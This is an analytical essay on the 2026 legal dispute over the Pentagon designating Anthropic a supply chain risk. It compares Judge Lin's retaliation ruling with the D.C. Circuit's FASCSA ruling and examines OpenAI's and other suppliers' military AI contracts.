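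In the risk assessment, Michael described a danger that grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it supposedly asked for an approval role. He said it grew further with Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and finally with the executive's question about the operation. The first two complaints are about what Anthropic would agree to, and the last two are about what it said. Michael concluded that such a company might disable Claude or secretly alter it. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly and done the damage later, which is a fair point against treating open disagreement as a sign of sabotage.

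Michael's email of 4 March is even harder to reconcile with that assessment. He thanked Amodei for a quick draft and asked for one remaining change, in a clause about bulk collection of data, replacing "only as permitted under" the law with "in accordance with" it. The difference may matter legally, since "only as permitted under" can forbid whatever the law does not expressly allow. Still, officials who believed that Anthropic might poison its software would be unlikely to negotiate over such a small change in wording. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some people at Anthropic and around Amodei thought the two sides had come "within inches" of a deal, and that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

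The memo leaked the same day. Amodei had written it on the evening of the bans, as OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. He called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "just straight up lies". He told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

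The memo may help to explain why the deal fell through. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said that the company had been having "productive conversations" with the Pentagon, but Michael then announced on X that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). The memo cannot explain the designations, because Hegseth signed them the day before it appeared and there is no sign in the record that he had seen it.

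The apology is the clearest case of Anthropic softening its language after the penalties began. It could be a small instance of deterrence, or Amodei may have regretted an intemperate message that insulted a competitor's staff. He did not withdraw either safety objection, and Anthropic sued four days after the removal order.

### What the dates can and cannot separate

Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon in private for months without penalty. Amodei set out both safety concerns in emails from December onwards, and Michael kept replying with drafts. The first known threat of a designation came on 24 February, after weeks of press coverage, and the bans came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin saw this as a sign that publicity had angered the government.

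But 27 February was also the deadline for signing. Before Amodei wrote the statement, Hegseth had set that date and threatened to cut Anthropic off from contractors and other agencies. So the statement cannot have caused the threat, although the January essay and the February interview might have. If Anthropic had refused privately, Hegseth would still have had to carry out the threat that same afternoon or back down.

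The history before 2026 does not settle the cause either. The government points out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which suggests that the refusal was decisive. But Anthropic's restrictions had also long been in force without punishment, which suggests that it was not. In early 2026, Anthropic was for the first time both rejecting an explicit demand from the Pentagon and arguing with it in the newspapers, so the timing fits both explanations. The federal appeals court in Washington named the refusal as the "impetus" in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

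Other suppliers had even less information at the time. Hegseth's letters to Anthropic gave no factual basis for the designations, and the company did not see Michael's risk assessment until 19 March. Until then, a competitor trying to work out what conduct to avoid had to rely mainly on the two social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's terms of service and its "rhetoric" together.

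## Two courts on whether Anthropic was punished for speaking

Judges in San Francisco and Washington later disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its terms or for its rhetoric. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

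Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Federal trial courts can hear challenges to a designation under Section 3252. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review an exclusion under FASCSA, according to that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. To win a retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response, though not necessarily the only one. For example, if a city closes a café partly because the kitchen is dirty and partly because the owner mocked the mayor, the owner can still meet the test.

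The city can still win if it proves that it would have closed the café anyway, for instance by showing that it closes every kitchen in that state. Showing that it could have closed the café is not enough. The burden of proof matters in Anthropic's case because the company refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon at about the same time. When the evidence fits both explanations, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose.

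The government has more freedom to act against speech when it is an employer or a customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking on a public matter against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. In *Umbehr*, the 1996 case about a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county commissioners, the Court extended this balancing to independent contractors. Under *Pickering*, the government can win even if it acted because of the speech, provided the speech disrupted its work badly enough. This gives an AI supplier less protection, since a programme office could argue that it can't work with a company that attacks the programme in the press.

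Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's statements concerned a contract negotiation and therefore weren't protected speech. Lin rejected this, relying partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York financial regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. The regulator said she was only regulating business conduct, but the Supreme Court let the group's lawsuit proceed. Officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships instead of its words. Hegseth's order to military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic closely resembles the regulator's alleged pressure on insurers.

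### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

The California dispute was mostly about motive, because the government did not contest that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. Lin began with the social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Her reading fits Hegseth's post, where he complained about rhetoric and virtue-signalling, better than Trump's, where he mentioned the terms of service in the same sentence as the strong-arming.

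Michael's risk assessment is stronger evidence. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the events that turned a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat. In the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin treated these passages as direct evidence of motive. They are hard to read any other way, because Michael gave Anthropic's statements to the press as one reason its risk level had risen.

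The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same measures on a supplier that refused quietly. Lin rejected this defence for two main reasons. The weaker one relies on a separate filing, in which government lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had signed on 27 February. But three days earlier Hegseth had offered to spare the company if it signed, and there is little reason to think he would have designated a supplier that had just given in.

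Lin's other reason was that nobody in the government's records discussed Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers, even though the Pentagon had worked with the company under the two restrictions for a long time. Michael's assessment is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In April, officials were also discussing Mythos, a new Anthropic model, with the company, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin thought people who feared sabotage would not behave this way.

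Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. Her main evidence was that Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the formal process had started. This is the most important finding in the order for other suppliers, because a public example works by deterring those who see it. Lin wrote that the audience would "presumably" be other AI companies and defence contractors. The qualifier is appropriate because she inferred the purpose from officials' actions and cited no message in which an official said that competitors should take note.

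The finding also explains why Lin did not apply the *Pickering* balancing test. The government had done more than end a contract, as a dissatisfied customer would. It had permanently barred Anthropic from every federal agency, told private companies to shun it, and tried to influence the behaviour of third parties, which Lin considered an exercise of governing power. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover measures beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under that test too, because the measures went much further than the supposed danger required. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

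#### What Section 3252 covers

Lin ruled that the designation was also unlawful under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code in a globalised industry. Two years later, the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A supplier that openly states what it will not allow does not fit that description.

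The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

The government claimed less danger as the case went on. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. His second sworn declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government never disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The remaining concern was that a future version might contain hidden flaws, a concern Lin said applies to many defence software suppliers.

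#### What the Pentagon may still do

Lin set aside the designation and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the wider bans. The Pentagon may still stop using Claude, lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a competitor, but it may not revive the order telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

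Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty officers face when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system they depend on. That is a serious point about the contract term and would justify choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why Michael's assessment of a technical risk dwelt on newspaper coverage.

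Michael wrote on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. He was right, because Lin's order did not affect the second designation under FASCSA.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They reviewed the decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, a narrower measure than Lin had reviewed. It did not include Trump's order to the civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

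#### The meaning of "manipulate"

Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk exists where "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or control how it works. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the words before it, and so covers only hostile acts. Readers often interpret lists this way. For example, a library rule against people who "steal, deface or otherwise handle" books probably doesn't cover someone reading them.

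The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this reading, training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation because it arranges how the model behaves. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

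The wording supports this reading, since Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA where Section 3252 has "adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the reading is very broad. Every developer shapes how its model behaves, and most train their models to refuse some requests. If all of that is manipulation, the definition covers almost every AI company, and the main protection left is the requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security and that no milder measure be reasonably available.

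#### Deference to the Pentagon

The majority largely deferred to Hegseth on those conditions. It asked only whether his determination was reasonable, and held that courts should resolve ambiguity in the government's favour where national security is involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The same three judges had been similarly cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

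The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion in Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and in the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract limits through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

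This argument avoids the weakness in Michael's first declaration. A refusal trained into the model would already be there when the Pentagon installed it, so Anthropic would not need to reach into a military network later. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version on the tasks they intend it for. Testing would probably catch a model that refuses to plan any strike, but it might miss one that hesitates only in a rare situation nobody thought to simulate. The fear therefore isn't absurd, although no supplier of a large language model could fully rule out such behaviour.

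The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic before excluding it, because they thought Anthropic's answers would not have changed the decision. In August, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a security risk, and Lin had relied on that case. The majority pointed to the urgency in Anthropic's case, including a war with Iran that began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

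#### No link between speech and penalty

The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in speech protected by the First Amendment and had suffered a serious penalty, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, and a buyer may exclude a supplier for that reason.

The two courts may have had different speech in mind. In the summary that opens the opinion, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin was mainly concerned with the company's more recent and more pointed public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Anthropic had never lost government work over its older advocacy, so that advocacy plausibly was not the cause. But the Pentagon seems unlikely to have been indifferent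 to the February press coverage, given what Michael wrote about it.

#### The dissent and other critics

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she could find no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her view, FASCSA requires malicious intent, just as Section 3252 does. She wrote that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her warning is about pressure on suppliers to agree to contract terms, which a company can face while remaining free to speak.

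The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether the majority's reasoning would make other suppliers a supply chain risk if they could disrupt a military system. Its examples were a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection and a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill. These examples may stretch the ruling, since neither company would be altering a product. The firm also warned that merely criticising the government might be enough to make a company a risk. The majority did not hold that, and found that speech had played no part. But the firm reports that the judges gave weight to Anthropic's stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy when they assessed whether the company was a risk.

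### The same facts read two ways

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Law on supply chain risk** | Section 3252: an "adversary" who might commit sabotage | FASCSA: "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| **Actions reviewed** | Trump's and Hegseth's public orders and the Section 3252 designation | The FASCSA exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work |
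| **Claude's refusals at the health agency** | A problem with the commercial model, which Anthropic helped to fix | Evidence that Anthropic's training can stop government work |
| **The dispute over a military operation** | One executive asked a question and took no further action | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed |
| **Continued dealings with Anthropic** | A sign that officials did not really fear sabotage | Too limited to undermine the designation |
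| **Main cause of the penalty** | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but he found no such requirement in FASCSA.

The two rulings conflict about motive, even though Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. The courts reviewed different actions, which explains only part of the conflict. The angriest language is in the social media posts, which were central to the California case, and a judge could find those posts retaliatory but see the formal exclusion as an ordinary, if harsh, contract decision. But Lin also found the formal Section 3252 designation retaliatory, largely because of Michael's memorandum.

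Each court settled on one main cause, but the record suggests two. Given Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing. Given Michael's memorandum, the publicity probably counted against the company once it had refused. Most plausibly, the refusal started the confrontation and the public criticism made the punishment harsher. If so, a supplier that had refused quietly might have lost the contract, and perhaps its place in classified systems, without the president telling every agency to drop it.

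Nobody can check this against a supplier that refused without objecting publicly. The nearest comparison is Google, which dropped out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest that same month, citing a lack of resources. The Pentagon is not known to have penalised it. But Google was leaving a competition, whereas Anthropic was restricting a system the military already relied on.

### The petition for a rehearing

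On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three D.C. Circuit judges, or the full court, to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected to the lack of notice and wrote that the judges had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation.

A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is difficult to defend when one of the judges thinks the ruling gives the defence secretary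 power over any contractor that disagrees with him. Still, full-court rehearings are rare. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls such petitions a long shot in general but gives this one a better chance than most, because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court.

In the California case, the Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) reported that the government appealed in April against Lin's temporary March order. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Steptoe and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote about both cases in October and November, and neither mentions an appeal against the August judgment. Mondaq noted after the September ruling that Lin's permanent injunction remained in force.

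For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work but may not enforce the wider bans. By 19 October it had still not posted the formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, a step Steptoe says is necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

### What each ruling means for the next company

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms should be free to criticise how the Pentagon uses its product. The majority treated Anthropic's public statements as protected and the exclusion as a serious penalty. If the Pentagon designated a company that had accepted every term but criticised it in a newspaper interview, the company would therefore need to prove only that the interview led to the designation. That could be harder to prove next time, because officials who have read the two opinions know not to mention the press in a risk assessment.

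The majority's reasoning about risk makes this freedom less secure. The judges upheld the exclusion partly because Anthropic was willing to enforce its limits through training, and a company's public statements are the easiest evidence of what it is willing to do. If a supplier signed an any-lawful-use clause and then told a reporter that no model should choose human targets, the Pentagon could say that it respects the company's right to that opinion but fears the company will train it into its next model. American courts often allow this kind of argument, since even lawful speech can be evidence of intent.

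One supporter of the Pentagon has already used Anthropic's warnings against it in this way, in a brief opposing the rehearing that cites the company's statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). No court has accepted such an argument against a supplier that signed. A cautious company might still conclude that some warnings are safer than others. Saying that nobody should use its model for a task could make the Pentagon wonder whether the company would disobey, while reporting that the model misidentifies one vehicle in twenty describes the product and reveals little about that.

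Lin's ruling gives the next company reason both to speak out and to fear doing so. She held that the government may not punish a supplier for public criticism, even when the criticism concerns a contract under negotiation, and she blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But she also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic, with penalties that threatened to cripple one of the largest AI companies. A smaller supplier might not survive long enough to get an injunction, or have the money to fight in two courts at once.

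The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA is also likely to matter more in future disputes. A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, while every company that challenges a FASCSA exclusion must go to the D.C. Circuit, wherever it is based. A defence secretary who has lost under Section 3252 and won under FASCSA has an obvious reason to choose FASCSA. The majority's finding about motive applies less widely, because it concerns what happened to Anthropic, and a later panel could find retaliation on different facts.

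## OpenAI and the other suppliers that signed

If the D.C. Circuit was right about the Pentagon's motive, a supplier that signed could have voiced the same worries as Anthropic and kept its contracts. OpenAI had tried this seven months before the ruling. On the evening of 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He wrote that the company had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also wanted a contract for classified work, and proposed to allow every use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

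The next morning, Altman told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, and that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Late that evening, he announced that OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. He praised the Pentagon's "deep respect for safety" and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

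Between the interview and the deal, OpenAI held a staff meeting where two of its national security officials, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, spoke. According to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, one of them said that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with blog posts that "the department got upset about". So OpenAI's managers believed, hours before signing, that public writing had damaged a competitor's relations with this customer. Judge Lin later found something close to this. The belief would be a good reason for caution, but it had not stopped Altman from appearing on television that morning.

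### The published wording

On 28 February OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI also announced three limits of its own, which the contract states more narrowly.

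| Limit OpenAI announced | Contract wording of 28 February |
| --- | --- |
| No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with the laws and directives the contract lists |
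| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring | The system will not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies |

Legal critics focused on the right-hand column. Charlie Bullock, quoted on longform.social, was surprised that so many observers thought the extract guaranteed "something significantly different from 'all lawful use'". He later made a similar point about Google's contract. If Pentagon policy lets a weapon attack without a person's approval, the first clause doesn't apply. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about these contracts in July, pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. EFF called the surveillance terms "weasel words" and asked what "unconstrained" means, and according to whom.

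OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* concluded from Hegseth's statement that if Anthropic's ban on such surveillance got in the way of "any lawful purpose", the government must think some of it is lawful. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon doesn't count analysing purchased location records as surveillance, which was the practice Anthropic was most worried about.

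OpenAI had another answer to the objection that laws and policies change. It said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the current standards even if it later relaxed them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means lawful when the customer acts, not when it signs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended the law at the time of signing. But one side's intention may not bind the other, and the contract extracts offer little support for OpenAI's reading. They give a date for only one Pentagon policy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. As Lawfare noted, nobody outside can assess how the freeze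 on standards works without the full agreement.

The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the 2023 version still governs its models, while under the critics' interpretation the new one will. Even if the 2023 version still applies, it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which falls well short of the ban OpenAI announced.

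### Cloud servers and cleared staff

OpenAI's better argument rests on how its models would be deployed, not on the wording. It said that the models would run only on cloud servers, never on "edge devices" such as drones. It also said that it would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of software and rules between a model and its users, and that it could itself run and update the classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the military. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

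The cloud restriction makes it hard to put the model inside a drone that has to keep working after it loses its data link. It does less to prevent a model in a data centre from picking targets and passing them to a weapon, or to an officer who approves them in seconds. Cleared staff might notice that, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public, and the only remedy OpenAI mentioned for a breach was ending the contract. OpenAI also published no clause that gives it the right to run these safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the contract would favour the company or the Pentagon if a classifier blocked a lawful request.

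Still, if OpenAI's description is accurate, it kept more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic's two limits were only written terms, whereas OpenAI gave up the contractual veto but kept classifiers that can block requests. If the Pentagon had worried mainly that a supplier might tamper with its model, it should have found those classifiers at least as alarming as Anthropic's usage policy. They would probably count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate". The Pentagon accepted them anyway, which suggests it cared more about who had the final say under the contract, or about how the company behaved, than about technical control.

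OpenAI also said that the Pentagon should not have designated its rival Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that "we have made our position on this clear to the government". It said it had asked officials to try to resolve things with Anthropic. OpenAI published this the day after Hegseth's announcement, when its own agreement was one day old. The Pentagon is not known to have objected.

### The amendment and Kalinowski's resignation

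Over the weekend Altman took questions on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Employees questioned the deal publicly, and enough users switched to Claude to make it the most popular app in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. On 2 March OpenAI added two sentences to the agreement. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

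Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the rushed deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

The sentence on purchased data was a gain. R Street Institute, relying on Axios, says Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal while Hegseth was posting the designation. The deal would reportedly have let the government collect and analyse Americans' location, browsing and financial records. This account rests on one unnamed source. If it is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within three days a protection it had just withheld from Anthropic. However, the new wording covers only intentional surveillance. An agency that targets a foreigner can also pick up the messages of Americans who write to that person, which intelligence agencies call incidental collection. Warren asked Hegseth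 whether the contracts allow this.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March over the agreement. Press reports often called her the company's robotics head. OpenAI objected to that title, saying she ran hardware and operations within Aditya Ramesh's division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

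Kalinowski accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but she objected that surveillance without a judge's oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", as quoted by Oreskovic (2026) in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*. She added that it was "about principle, not people" and that she respected Altman. Altman had more or less conceded her point about haste five days earlier. OpenAI had written that it stayed out of classified work until then because it did not feel its safeguards were ready. It may have finished the safeguards that week, but its talks with the Pentagon had also sped up because of the dispute with Anthropic.

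Other OpenAI employees had already signed the open letter urging their managers to resist the Pentagon's pressure, and some later supported Anthropic in court.

### The principles of July 2026

OpenAI kept talking about military uses after the protests died down. In May it wrote to Amnesty International that democratic governments must understand the risks of advanced AI as well as its capabilities (OpenAI (2026)). On 8 July it published five pages of principles for national security work, which it said also apply to its existing Pentagon contract. David Kris, a national security expert, helped draft them, and OpenAI held listening sessions with staff.

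The document says OpenAI "will not support" mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) made without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or oversight. It defines surveillance more fully than the contract extracts do, and also rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights or to fabricate evidence.

The principles are looser on weapons than the February announcement, in which OpenAI said that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI now objects to systems that find and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters", and says that people need not approve "every discrete system action". A commander could apparently choose the type of target, the area and the time limit, then let the system attack within them. Uses related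 to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they get closer review. OpenAI maintains that its February restrictions are consistent with these principles, but that is true only if "direct" in February already meant "direct without enough human control", as in the contract, and the announcement did not suggest that meaning.

The same document is more candid than the February page about how human control can fail. It warns that as AI becomes part of military routine, the people checking its output may defer to it, lack the time to assess it, or be unable to step in. It also says that some laws may have to change before deployment is appropriate.

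In the accompanying announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI backed legislation on "some of the highest-risk military uses of AI", including surveillance and autonomous weapons, but did not name a bill. It described its role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone". In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking, in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to write safeguards for.

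### Deterred, redirected or undeterred

OpenAI kept speaking about the general dangers. Altman became more outspoken when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and the company published a list of unacceptable uses four months after the designation. It doesn't seem to have lost business as a result. In September, Michael told reporters that military users of the Maven targeting system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

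OpenAI redirected its concerns to Congress. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it could not use its models for certain purposes, whereas OpenAI gave the Pentagon the right to all lawful uses, put its own safeguards around the model and asked Congress to narrow what is lawful. There is a respectable case for OpenAI's approach, because a statute would bind every supplier and elected legislators have a better claim to decide such questions than Altman or Amodei. But Congress is slow, and the military can use the models while legislators deliberate.

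Some of what OpenAI left unsaid could be a sign of deterrence. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that his own product was not reliable enough. OpenAI gave no such reason on its February page, and relied on architecture, law and the Pentagon's good intentions. The July principles say that AI must be "reliable enough for the purpose", but don't name a military purpose for which OpenAI's models are not reliable enough. OpenAI also promises that its decisions about particular uses will build up into a kind of case law, but it will share this "with the company", so the public may never see a refusal.

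A supplier might write this way out of fear of the Pentagon or simply to win sales. Either motive could also explain the loosened weapons wording. OpenAI attributes the "evolution in our approach" to changes in capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment. No published evidence shows that anyone softened their wording because of what had happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI's experience is also an imperfect test of the Pentagon's tolerance of criticism. OpenAI differed from Anthropic in tone as well as in signing, since Altman criticised one threat mildly and praised the department the same day. At the time, the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude. It might respond differently to a supplier that signed and then attacked a particular military operation in the newspapers, but no large AI developer is known to have done this.

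### The suppliers that said less

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, quotes none of the companies, and the only limit it mentions is the phrase "lawful operational use". It says the companies share the department's conviction that American leadership depends on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

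The suppliers' silence means different things for different companies. xAI makes a general-purpose model much like Claude, so it could have raised the same objections. It had accepted "all lawful purposes" in February, and Axios reported no conditions. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which mainly provide the servers that run other firms' models, and they may know little about how those models fail. He also said that the Pentagon had sought out open-source models. A developer that hands over such a model has little control over it afterwards, though it can still publish the model's weaknesses. According to Warren, Reflection had not publicly released any model, so outsiders had none to test.

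Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". But she told DefenseScoop (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026) that the military must now train its users against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. A supplier could have raised the same concern without refusing anything.

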